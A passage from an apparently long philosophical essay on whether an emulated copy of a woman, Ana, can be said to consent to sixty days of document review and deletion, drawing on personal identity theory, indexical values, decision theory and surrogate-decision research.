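On other accounts, the copy did agree in a sense. David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, argues that two people exist all along and share a single life until the division. In his example, one of them dies soon afterwards and the other lives for many years, which is close to Ana's situation. If Lewis is right, the person who faces deletion on day sixty was there when the client called and took part in the decision. But before the division the two share every thought, so neither can wish for something for herself alone. Lewis therefore interprets their wish to survive as a wish that at least one of them survives. Similarly, Ana's decision could not have meant "I will do it" for one of them and "she will do it" for the other. At most, they both agreed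 to a rule under which one of them would do the review.

According to *stage theory*, a person is a momentary thing, and claims about her past and future are claims about suitably related people at other times. In *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, Kaiserman (2019) gives the example that "I will be in France" is true if someone in the future who has the right relation to the speaker is there. By the same reasoning, the copy's statement "I agreed to this" is true because someone with the right relation to the copy did agree. But whether such statements are true depends on which relation the speaker means. A woman who steps into a teleporter survives if the relation is psychological and does not if it is bodily, and Kaiserman points out that knowing this does not tell her whether to step in. Likewise, the copy's "I agreed" could be true in a sense that has no moral importance.

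The answer might even depend on whether one looks forwards or backwards. In *Asymmetric Personal Identity*, Theodore Sider imagines a man called Mitty who lives a dull suburban life by day and fights crime by night. Nighttime Mitty can truly say that he had a boring day, but Daytime Mitty, who does not know that the other exists, would be wrong to say that he will fight crime this evening. If copying worked like this, the copy could truly say "I agreed", although Ana could not truly have said "I will do the review". That would not be enough for prior consent, because a person who consents in advance accepts something that she herself will undergo, as a patient does when she signs a form accepting a scar.

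Limbaugh (2016) attributes to Eric Olson and several others the view that each of us is a human organism. On this view, even a first emulation is not the person whose brain it came from, so that person's consent would be no more the emulation's own than a stranger's would be.

### Being, inheriting and remembering

When the copy says "I agreed to this", it could mean that it is the person who agreed, that it has inherited that person's commitments, or just that it remembers agreeing, which is not enough to support Ana's defence.

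Parfit uses the term *quasi-memory* for remembering an experience from the inside, whether or not it was one's own. A company that can edit its copies could give each of them a memory of signing a contract. They would recall the signing as vividly as Ana's copy recalls the client's call, even though nobody had agreed to anything. The memory Ana's copy has is genuine, so it is good evidence that somebody agreed and of what she was thinking, but it leaves open whether that agreement counts as the copy's own.

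Commitments can perhaps pass from one person to another. If they could not, and if Parfit is right that neither successor is the original, a woman could escape her debts by copying herself, because the person who borrowed the money would no longer exist. That seems absurd, so at least some obligations should survive copying. In an earlier paper, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) suggested that it may make sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, although most of us do not think our own commitments bind our children. He also noticed that promises are asymmetric. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. But if I promise that all *my* later selves will help you, you could reasonably reply that I can bind only my present self.

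Parfit thinks it plausible that commitments weaken as the psychological connections between earlier and later selves weaken. This does not release a new copy from Ana's commitments, because it is as closely connected to her as anyone could be. Weakening connections would matter more for copies of copies. In Parfit's example of people who reproduce by dividing, the fiftieth in line has none of the memories or aims that distinguished the first.

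Suppose, then, that the copy does inherit Ana's commitments, including her promise to the client. The client wants someone to read the documents and does not care whether Ana or the copy does it. Ana is bound by the same promise, so it gives her no reason to be the one who stays at home.

Ana may also have made a resolution to herself. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If the copy is Ana, it both made and received this promise and can release itself, and if it is someone else, it never made the promise at all. A defender could reply that both successors now hold the claim jointly, like business partners, so neither can cancel it alone. But partners who share everything equally would also have equal claims to the home and the fee.

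The *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a short story in the form of a user manual, imagines commitments that pass to copies with no memory of making them. LoadBear is a man frozen in 2028 and later emulated. By 2040, his running copies have agreed to let anyone download his mind and start new copies, provided that users meet certain conditions. Users must not impose an unreasonable starting debt, and must either give the copy a fair chance to pay it off or free it. They must not torture the copy, and they must let it contact outsiders. New copies start from his mind as it was when he died, so they have to learn from a script that the agreement is in force. A copy has reason to cooperate even if it does not feel bound by the agreement, because the user can slow it down or delete it, and because a reputation for keeping his word improves the chances that some LoadBear will survive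 indefinitely. The user needs a copy's own consent to roll it back to an earlier state, and a copy that has not agreed to its deletion will almost certainly resist.

### Taking consent back

Even if the copy is Ana in every sense that matters, it can change its mind. A patient can tell the surgeon to stop at any time before the anaesthetic, and a volunteer can normally leave a drug trial halfway through. By signing the form, they gave the doctors permission but did not oblige themselves to continue. So if Ana's consent counts as the copy's because they are one person, the copy can also withdraw it.

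A contract is harder to get out of, but common-law courts generally make someone who walks out on a job pay for the loss rather than finish the work. In this case, the copy has no money to pay with, because Ana has it.

Ana could try to make her consent irrevocable, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Psychiatrists call it a *Ulysses contract* when a patient with recurring mania, for example, asks to be treated during her next episode even if she refuses then. Parfit's example is a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. He explains such cases by saying that addiction, extreme stress or pain, and extraordinary temptation can cloud someone's judgement. Most of us believe that a person whose judgement is clear can always release others from a promise they made to him, whatever it said. A general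 may order his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but if he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

On its first morning, the copy thinks as clearly as Ana did when she took the job. Ana's plan caused the exhaustion that a defender might say has clouded the copy's judgement by day thirty-seven, and it would be odd if harsher work made the worker's objections count for less. A Ulysses contract is also supposed to serve the person it restrains, as when the patient recovers or Odysseus sails home, but the copy faces deletion.

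Disputes over dementia raise the same problem, but there the earlier decision may have to hold for years. Dworkin argued that the patient's earlier wishes should prevail. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that people write advance directives with little idea of what their later life will be like, and that the patient's present interests should count. Buccafurni's *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity* (2004) separates two objections to following these directives. The first is that if dementia has turned the patient into a different person, the directive is someone else's. The second is that following it may violate the patient's present autonomy, even if she is still the same person. The second objection is harder for Ana to answer, since her copy can still decide for itself.

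Parfit describes one case in which a clear-headed change of mind might not count. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he is gone and that her husband is a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel she is still bound, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it.

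Before copying herself, Ana could similarly make the technician who runs the computer promise to ignore any request from the copy to stop. If the copy asks to stop on its first morning, it still has all of Ana's ideals, so it is the same self in Parfit's sense and can release the technician from the promise. Suppose instead that it asks on day fifty, after changing so much that the technician feels loyal only to the Ana who took the job. The technician is then treating the copy as a different self, and Ana can no longer say that the copy agreed. The two cases also differ because the Russian gave up land, which his older self could live without, while the technician's promise would keep an unwilling worker at a desk.

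### Shorter-lived beings within one life

People make sacrifices for their own futures without consulting anyone, and a defender might ask why Ana's copy is any different. A recent dispute in metaphysics suggests that even these sacrifices may impose on others. Many philosophers think that people extend through time in roughly the way that roads extend through space. If so, the stretch of a woman's life from last Tuesday to next Friday is as real as a stretch of road between two villages. Mark Johnston calls these shorter-lived beings *personites*. In Kaiserman's account, Johnston's argument that personites matter morally has four steps.

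1. Every person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, whatever came before or after them, one has moral status only if the other does.
3. Every personite is exactly like some possible person who appears fully formed, as Athena did from the head of Zeus, and dies suddenly.
4. So every personite has moral status.

Johnston takes the strange consequences of personites as a reason to doubt that they exist. For example, a man who works through a miserable crash course in Hungarian before a holiday in Hungary enjoys the trip more as a result, but some personite endures the whole course and ceases to exist before the plane leaves. Consent is also a problem. Old friends behave familiarly with each other because of an understanding that grew up over years, and a personite that began this morning had no part in it.

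One reply to Johnston sounds like Ana's defence. Montminy and Russo (2024) argue in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites* that nobody wrongs the Hungarian learner's personite. It shares all his thoughts, so it wants him to have a good time in Hungary, and later he does. It gets what it wants, much as Ana's copy gets to see money go to a cause it cares about.

Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, doubts that a personite makes its own choices, because it can think only what the man thinks and so cannot consider what it wants for itself. If it does not make its own choices, that may be a problem in its own right. He also describes a father who makes his seven-year-old daughter do her homework. She will benefit when she gets a good job at twenty-one, but she may not care about that yet, so a personite that lasts only until her eighth birthday does not seem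 to get anything it wants.

Kaiserman rejects the third step of Johnston's argument. If people are momentary, as the stage theory holds, no stretch of a life is exactly like a person, and the argument gives no reason to think such stretches matter. Noonan answers with a case in which surgeons move the learner's brain into a new body before the trip and destroy the old body. The animal suffers through the course but never sees Hungary. According to the stage theory, it still matters as much as the man does, because the man and the animal in his chair are the same thing at this moment.

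Whoever is right, this dispute gives Ana little help once the copy is running. The best reason for thinking a person can consent for a personite is that the two never have separate thoughts, but the copy has its own thoughts from its first morning. Noonan's doubt also applies to the pair in Lewis's account before the copying, because the one who faces deletion took part in the decision but could not have refused unless the other did too. And the man who learned Hungarian goes on to enjoy his holiday, whereas nobody who lives through the document review will benefit afterwards.

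### What Ana can expect before copying

Parfit thinks someone about to divide could plan for one successor to roam the world and the other to stay at home. Each would inherit the plan and carry it out unless he changed his mind. A man who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher could have both careers this way, and each successor would be glad of the other's success. Parfit expects trouble when the man is torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire. The man cannot simply give the duty to one successor, because that successor will be just as torn as he was. Parfit asks, "Why should he be the one to do my unpleasant duty?"

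Ana might say that she took a gamble. After the copying, two people would remember making the decision, and one of them would do the review. If she made nine copies, nine of the ten people who remembered it would do the review. She could see this as accepting a one-in-two or nine-in-ten risk of sixty days' work and deletion. People have wide freedom to take risks with their own lives, so the copies would be like gamblers who lost.

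This is a real gamble only if there is something Ana does not know. If she has a soul that could go to either successor, she does not know which one will get it. Parfit agrees that the outcome might be random on such a view, but he thinks we have good evidence against the view. Without a soul or something similar, Ana already knows that one woman will stay at home and the copies will work, and nothing further about where *she* will end up is left to chance. If she instead thinks she will go wherever her present hardware goes, she takes no risk, and her decision is entirely about other people.

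If all ten woke up in identical rooms after the copying, each would have reason to think there was a 90% chance that she was a copy. But her uncertainty would be about which of the ten she already was, and Ana had decided before any of them woke up which one would go free.

Thinking in terms of risk also hides how much work Ana is creating. Suppose the client has plenty of documents and each copy works for sixty days.

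| Copies made | Ana's supposed risk of doing the review | Expected days of review, counted as a risk | Total days of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | 54 | 540 |
| 99 | 99% | 59.4 | 5,940 |

Going from nine copies to ninety-nine adds 5,400 days of work but only 5.4 days to the burden Ana would count as her own. Her supposed chance of deletion rises by nine percentage points, while ninety more copies face deletion. If she accepted Parfit's view that her relation to each successor is about as good as ordinary survival, she would have no reason to divide the burden by the number of successors. She should care about each copy's sixty days roughly as much as about sixty such days in her own future, which gives the figures in the last column.

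Repeated copying would make the gamble look better than it is. After Ana has done this twenty times, the original Ana remembers twenty decisions that caused her no hardship, and the copies who could have told her about theirs no longer exist.

The odds still help test Ana's sincerity. If she would refuse a nine-in-ten chance of doing the review herself, she can hardly claim that her copies accepted it. But even if she would take those odds, her decision was not a gamble that the copies lost. A gambler who loses had some chance of winning, and Ana's plan never gave any copy a chance of staying at home. Drawing lots after the copying would have given each of them that chance.

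## Why the same values can lead copy and original to different answers

If Ana and her copy drew lots immediately after the copying, both would hope "that I stay at home", but only one of them could get her wish. Their hopes would conflict because some wishes, like this one, are about whoever has them. Different experiences could not explain the conflict, since neither would have had time to change.

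Philosophers call such wishes *indexical*, after words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. A *self-regarding value* is indexical. The wish "that I do not suffer" is about Ana when Ana holds it and about the copy when the copy does. An *impersonal value*, such as the wish that fewer children die of malaria, is about the same children whoever holds it. The copy inherits both kinds of value from Ana, but only the impersonal ones are sure to lead them both to prefer the same outcomes.

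### One state of mind in two people

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed from the start that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he could think "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no other description of him can replace the "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could have correctly thought "he is making a mess" and pushed his cart faster to catch up.

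Perry concludes that we should distinguish a person's state of mind from what the person believes by being in it. Shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, and we would expect each to check their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. The idea that "I" is special in this way still has critics, and Perry (2022) defended it again in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*.

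His distinction exposes an ambiguity in the first premise of Ana's defence, that the copy starts with the same values as the original. If this means that copying reproduces Ana's states of mind, it is true by definition. But the conclusion that the copy would agree to the plan follows only if Ana and the copy want the same thing to happen. When a value is self-regarding, they can be in the same state of mind and want opposite things.

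Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, applied the same idea to desire. He borrows Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without finding out who or where he is. Lewis then imagines a world containing several people who fit everything Lingens knows about himself, some of whom find the way out while the others stay lost. Lingens wants to live in this world "as one of its winners", but he neither likes nor dislikes the world as such. Ana's plan creates such a world, with a winner and a loser who remember the same life, and Ana likes it because she will be the winner.

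Lewis also describes two gods who know every fact about their world and want it to be exactly as it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and neither much cares. If Ana's values were like theirs, her copy would not mind finding out that it was the one at the desk.

The copy's first moments resemble another case in Lewis's paper. A madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Everything in his head that bears on this belief may match what was once in Hume's, but only Hume's belief was true. Until the copy learns otherwise, it may believe that it is Ana and that somebody else is about to spend sixty days reviewing documents. If asked then whether the plan should go ahead, it would say yes, for the same reasons Ana did. When it found out that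 it was the copy, its values would stay the same, but it would learn, like Perry in the supermarket, that the person with the problem was itself.

The copy's first answer would not count as consent, because the copy thought someone else would bear the burden. So when Ana predicts what her copy would say, she has to imagine a copy that knows it is the copy. She can easily get this wrong, because she has already decided whether she agrees to the plan, but may never have considered whether she would agree to be the one who does the work.

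### A worked example

Suppose Ana and her copy both value what the fee does for the cause at 10. The hardship of the work, including the sixty days and the deletion, counts as 30 for whoever does it. Each of them counts another's hardship a fifth as much as their own. Turning down the job counts as 0, and a copy that refuses suffers no penalty.

Ana's sum is 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 10 − 6 = +4, so she takes the job.

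The copy's sum is 10 − 30 = −20, so it refuses.

Ana and the copy follow the same rule. Each counts the gain to the cause, then subtracts their own hardship in full and a fifth of anyone else's. They disagree because the hardship of 30 falls on the copy, so the copy subtracts 30 and Ana subtracts 6. Whenever the fee is worth between 6 and 30 to the cause, Ana will accept it and the copy will refuse.

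| Gain to the cause | Weight given to another's hardship | Ana's sum | The copy's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | +4 | −20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −5 | −20 |
| 10 | 1 | −20 | −20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | +34 | +10 |
| 40 | 1 | +10 | +10 |

With a weight of 1, the copy and the original care equally about hardship, whoever suffers it. They then get the same sum and give the same answer, which is no when the cause gains 10 and yes when it gains 40. Impartial values therefore guarantee that the two agree, but both may refuse.

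Only Ana's sum depends on the weight, because Ana has no hardship for the copy to consider. When the cause gains 10, she accepts the job only if the weight she gives the copy's hardship is below a third. She goes ahead because she cares much less about the copy's suffering than the copy does.

Real values are less tidy than this, and nobody could measure them on such a scale, but the disagreement does not depend on the exact numbers. It can arise whenever the burden falls on one of the two and each minds her own hardship more than the other's. Ana has unusually good evidence about the copy's mind, but if she honestly does the sum from the copy's side, that evidence indicates that it would refuse.

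In online discussions about copying, people make very different predictions about how they would treat a copy. One expected to value all the copies equally, at least at first. Another thought of a copy as a separate person, to help as one would help a close friend. A third would care about both successors beforehand but expected each to stop caring about the other as soon as the copying was over. One person planned to wake up and immediately sign a contract promising to pay a bystander their life savings if they failed to treat the other copies well. These are guesses about a situation nobody has been in, so they are poor evidence of what copies would do. But several of them assume that a person and their copy could come into conflict even though they had the same values just before the copying.

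In *Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post, Wei Dai asks how to build a selfish agent. The answer affects whom a copy of that agent would care about. The agent's goals could contain a fixed, detailed description of one individual. A copy would keep serving that individual, so if the description fitted only Ana, her copy would look after Ana and not itself. Wei Dai points out that people cannot have started out this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Alternatively, an agent could begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observed something, stop caring about anyone who had not observed the same thing. If Ana's copy worked this way, it would stop caring about Ana once it saw the desk and she, at home, did not.

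A comment under the post suggests that a selfish value could point to whoever has it. It compares this to the number a computer uses to find something in its memory. The same number leads to different data when it is copied to a different computer.

Another comment there describes a simpler case than Ana's. An egoist is about to undergo copying, after which one of the two successors will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other successor two units, since both successors will be its future self. But the chooser is an egoist too, so it takes the one unit for itself. The original egoist knew everything about the chooser's values and shared them, yet would have chosen differently.

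### When the answer carries over

Some minds would not have this problem. Bostrom and Shulman note that AIs with non-indexical goals, which do not refer to the AI that has them, can be copied to produce a population with identical motives. Watching some of these copies would provide a lot of data for predicting what the others will do. If an AI cares only about how many proofs get checked, it makes no difference to its goal which copy checks them, so Ana's defence fits such an AI much better than it fits her.

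A value can also contain the word "my" and still carry over to the copy, as long as one outcome can satisfy both copy and original. Ana and her copy have the same sister, so "that my sister recovers" is a wish about the same woman, and both would work for it. They also have the same husband, but "that my husband comes home to me tonight" puts them in competition, because each wants him to come home to her.

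The members of Shulman's superorganisms might accept deletion because they take a broad view of survival or because they are devoted to a cause. Either reason could lead a copy to accept Ana's plan. A broad view of survival would change what the copy counts as its own gain or loss, while devotion would change how much weight it gives the cause.

The broad view makes deletion less bad. Shulman notes that someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might see being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. He also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that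 the survey covered only a person's successors. Ana's copy would have to take comfort in Ana's survival, and Ana is more like a sibling than a successor, since both continue from the same earlier person and neither continues from the other.

Suppose that 22 of the copy's 30 units come from deletion and 8 from the sixty days of work. If the copy thinks it loses nothing by deletion as long as Ana is still alive, its sum becomes 10 − 8 = +2, and it accepts. But Ana must then apply the same view to herself, because she can't consistently treat the copy as herself when she considers its deletion and as somebody else when she considers its work. If the copy continues her life as well as she does, its sixty days should matter to her as much as sixty days of her own, and her sum is also +2. The broad view also doesn't reduce the 8 units, since forgetting a hardship doesn't undo it. If the sixty days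 counted for 15 units instead, the copy would refuse even if it had no fear of deletion.

Devotion to a cause increases the value a copy places on what its sacrifice achieves. Shulman's soldier values her country more than the 30. She relies on other copies to carry on her projects, and Ana's copy could rely on Ana for that. Shulman adds that a *consequentialist*, someone who judges acts only by how much good they do, might approve of replacing one emulation with another that would do more good. He thinks the people most likely to be emulated would combine such values with a broad view of survival and an aptitude for work.

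To illustrate how unusual these minds would be, Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. In a country of people who care about their own survival, each person would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might see these losses as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions and replacements, since it could soon build new hardware and fill it with copies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that superorganisms would also weaken the law, which relies on people fearing punishment for themselves. States might have to threaten the group's goals instead, or punish whoever created its members.

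Most people's values are mixed. Ana may care a great deal about her cause and still not want to be the one who suffers for it. If so, she has the same kind of motive as the soldier but not enough of it, and the same will be true of her copy. Shulman mentions that someone planning to be copied would have reason to make the copies care about one another, but doing so would change the values that Ana's defence relies on.

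### Keeping a deal that no longer pays

A defender of Ana might accept that the copy would rather not do the work but argue that it should do the work anyway. This argument comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The usual example is a case from Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver for miles will take him home for a large reward. He cannot pay until he gets there, and he lies so badly that the driver can tell whether he will pay. Once he is home, paying only costs him money. But if he is the sort of person who would then refuse, the driver will know and leave him behind.

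Under *causal decision theory*, the most popular formal account, an agent should consider only what the choice in front of it will bring about. The man should therefore not pay when he gets home, although he would have been better off in the desert if he were known to ignore this advice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a theory on which he should pay. An agent should consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another, wherever that procedure is at work. The driver's prediction depends on how the man decides, so a procedure that leads him to pay also gets him the ride.

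In *updateless decision theory* (UDT), a closely related idea, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, even after learning that the policy will leave it worse off. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post that credits the idea to Wei Dai, sums up the attitude this requires: "You're all your copies at once."

On this argument, Ana makes copies only if she expects them to do the work. A copy that enjoys its first morning and then quits is like the man who gets his ride and then refuses to pay. If copies generally behaved that way, nobody would make any.

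This argument is most plausible when there are many copies. Suppose the client needs nine, and each one's work adds 10 to the cause. A copy that considers only its own contribution gets −20 and refuses. But all nine started from the same state and face the same question, so they will very likely give the same answer. If all nine work, the cause gains 90. Each copy subtracts 30 for its own burden and 6 for each of the other eight, which leaves 90 − 30 − 48 = +12. If all nine refuse, each gets 0. So every copy prefers all of them working to none working, though each would do even better by refusing while the others worked. With these numbers, all working is better than all refusing for any group of seven or more.

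The nine copies are in a version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which the choices that are best for each person leave everyone worse off. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, thinks emulations would take theories like Yudkowsky and Soares's more seriously than humans do. Humans can play the dilemma against exact replicas of themselves only in a thought experiment, but someone could copy an emulation nineteen times and have all twenty play it. Recent copies would make strongly correlated choices, and Oesterheld expects them to learn to take advantage of this, though he doubts it would matter much in practice.

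In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives absurd advice. Suppose someone is already blackmailing you and will ruin you unless you pay one dollar. Under the theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz thinks you should pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people in the online rationality community take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

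Schwarz suggests that another way to make agents cooperate is to have them care about each other. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the woman cares only about her own sentence, she does better by confessing, whatever her clone does. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, confessing is never better than staying silent.

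Caring about each other has the opposite effect on Ana's nine copies. If each copy gave the others' hardship full weight, the total for all nine working would be 90 − 270 = −180, and they would refuse together. Cooperation creates hardship for Ana's copies, whereas it spares the clones, who spend two years in prison between them instead of ten if they stay silent. Each of Ana's copies likes the arrangement only because that copy discounts what the other eight go through.

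When there is only one copy, the reply also requires that the copy gained something from the deal. The man in the desert would have died without the ride, but before Ana made the copy, there was no one who needed her to make it. Suppose first that the copy places no value on merely having existed. A policy of always doing the work gives it −20, while a policy of always refusing gives 0, because Ana then never makes a copy. Refusing is the better policy, just as it is against the blackmailer. A copy that followed Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would therefore refuse, and if Ana could predict this, she would have to do the review herself.

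The answer changes if the copy does value having existed, say at 25. Once awake, it has the 25 whatever it does, so refusing leaves it with 25 and working leaves it with 5. But if it considers the policy as a whole, the choice is between 5 and never existing, and it should work. This matches the case in the desert, provided it makes sense to compare a life with no life.

Schwarz uses a similar case against the theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father probably faced the same decision and made it by the functional theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So on the functional theory he should have children and be miserable. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reply to Schwarz, accepts this result.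 But the same reasoning would let a copier argue that the more a mind values existing, the worse the conditions under which it ought to keep working, because almost any terms are better than never having lived.

It is also unclear who is supposed to have chosen the policy in advance. Before the copying there was only Ana, and she chose knowing she would stay at home. A fairer test would be to imagine an Ana who does not know whether she will be the original or the copy. Ignoring any value in merely existing, she has an even chance of bearing the full hardship of 30 and an even chance of counting it as 6, which averages 18. The job Ana took gains the cause only 10, so she would refuse it. If the cause gained 20, she would accept, and the copy, whose own sum would be −10, might then have a reason of this kind to go along with work it would rather avoid.

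### Whether a reason to comply is consent

Suppose the reply works in some case, and the copy has good reason to do the review. Consent waives a claim, but having a reason to go along with something does not. A bank clerk with a gun to his head has an excellent reason to open the safe. Schwarz thinks a victim of blackmail should pay the dollar, but that does not mean the victim has agreed to be blackmailed.

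The man in the desert seems different because he promised to pay. In a version without the promise, the driver finds him unconscious, somehow tells from his face that he would pay for a ride, takes him home and hands him the bill. According to the functional theory, he has as much reason to pay as before, since the driver's prediction still depended on how he decides. He may also feel grateful. But the driver could not truthfully say that he had promised to pay. Ana's copy is in the same position, except that it has less to be grateful for.

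A defender could also argue that if the copy has good reason to work, a rational copy would see this and agree if asked, so the copy hypothetically consents. But this replaces the copy with an ideally rational version of it. Substituted judgment follows the choice a patient would actually make, even if it is mistaken, rather than the one she ought to make. Ana's copy reasons the way Ana does, so if Ana would decide to keep the money once she got home from the desert, her copy would probably find her argument about policies unconvincing too.

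Oesterheld expects emulations to feel more responsible for their own existence than humans do, since another copy of them made the decision, and therefore to resent it less. He allows that some might resent it anyway, citing the newly made copy at the start of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A feeling of responsibility might well keep Ana's copy working. But people also feel responsible for things they never agreed to, as a son might for his late father's debts, so the feeling does not show that the copy accepted the work.

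Ana can still present the decision theory and the numbers to the copy on its first morning. If it is convinced and agrees, while free to refuse, she has its actual consent and no longer needs to predict it. If it refuses, it may be making a mistake about decision theory, but people are entitled to turn down work for bad reasons.

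## How the copy changes after copying

Even if Ana's copy is free to refuse and agrees to the review on its first morning, it agrees before it has opened a document. By the last evening, it will remember sixty days that Ana did not live through, and it may have stopped agreeing long before then.

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007), Hanson leaned towards thinking that copies would diverge quickly enough for us to treat them mostly as separate individuals. Yet later in the exchange he imagined an emulation called John Smith who avoids a minimum wage by staffing a business with 10,000 copies of himself. At Hanson's made-up prices, legal wages would cost John $1,000,000 a year, while running the copies would cost only $10,000. Hanson presumed the copies were "not going to complain". They might not on the first day, but 10,000 copies live through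 3.65 million days in a year. Even if each copy had only a one-in-a-million chance of complaining on any given day, John should expect three or four complaints that year.

### Where the differences come from

New information is the simplest cause of change. On day twelve, Ana's copy might find a memo showing that the client hid a safety defect, while Ana is at home and knows nothing about it.

Tiredness and pain also change what people will agree to. Software that closely reproduces a human brain would presumably reproduce boredom and the need for sleep, even though computer hardware does not get tired. Ana could have an engineer edit these out, but then she would be predicting how a mind that is no longer quite a copy of hers would respond.

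The copy may also grow attached to people Ana has never met. It might exchange messages every day with Teo, a paralegal at the client's office, and look forward to them by the fifth week, so that deletion would now mean losing Teo as well.

Finally, the copy may feel differently about being a copy after a month without a home to go back to than it did on the first morning, when it learned what it was and its self-regarding wishes already gave it reason to disagree with Ana. Hughes mentions David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send short-lived clones to work for them. The clones last only 48 hours, yet they have crises over whether they are the same person as the original or a separate person with a right to life. A novel isn't evidence of how real copies would react, but two days does seem long enough for the question to come up.

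### Changed values and changed judgments

If the copy withdraws on day twelve because of the memo, its values may not have changed. Ana and the copy both dislike helping companies hide defects, but only the copy knows that it is doing so. One way to check is to send Ana the memo. If she says she would never have taken the job had she known, she and the copy still value the same things.

Suppose instead that on day forty the copy no longer cares about the cause that will get the fee. It is well rested and has no new facts about the charity. Ana could read everything the copy has read and still disagree with it. The copy's values have changed, which makes the first premise of her defence false for the rest of the copy's life.

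In many cases, it will be harder to tell whether the copy's values have changed. Its friendship with Teo is one example, because the answer depends on how the value is described. Ana has always wanted her friends to be all right, and if that is the value, the copy has kept it and simply has a new friend. If the value is "that Teo is all right", the copy has a value that Ana lacks. Exhaustion can also make it hard to tell. A copy that begs to stop at midnight and is content to go on after breakfast has probably not changed its values twice, but if it feels the same way every midnight for a month, that is evidence that something is wrong with the job.

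The distinction matters because Ana's defence can fail even if the copy's values stay fixed. She needs the copy to agree, and whether it agrees depends on both its values and its beliefs about what the work is like and what it achieves. If a method froze the copy's values on the first morning, the copy could still read the memo and change those beliefs.

### Burdens that nobody can picture beforehand

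Some information cannot be conveyed in a message. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences, such as seeing colour for the first time, teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. Paul calls these experiences epistemically transformative. Personally transformative experiences change what a person cares about most. Having a first child is often both. According to Paul, a woman deciding whether to have one cannot properly compare how she would feel as a mother with her present life, because she doesn't know what motherhood will be like for her, and the preferences she would use to judge it may change once the child is born.

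Ana has reviewed documents before, so she knows something about how tedious it is. But she has never lived with a fixed last day, or been a copy whose whole life apart from the original was one job. If Paul is right, Ana has no informed attitude to these things, and a perfect copy of her would start out without one too.

Paul suggests that people facing such choices can instead decide based on whether they want to find out what the new life is like. This doesn't help Ana, because she would be making that choice for somebody else.

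A common reply to Paul is that we can ask people who have had the experience. But parents disagree with one another, and a woman deciding whether to have a child can't be sure which of them she resembles. Ana has a much better source, because her current copy is as much like her next one as anyone could be. She can ask it on day thirty and again on day fifty-nine whether it would have agreed had it known. She still won't know how the last evening feels, but she needs only the copy's answer to predict consent. Her second copy can therefore start with far better information than her first, provided that she asks the first one and keeps a record. The case for hypothetical consent is weakest for the first copy, because there is no earlier copy to ask.

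### How well known values predict an answer

Medical researchers have tested how often people who know a patient well can predict what that patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and *surrogates*, the relatives or others who would decide for them. Researchers asked each patient which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogate to guess the patient's answers. Across 151 situations and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

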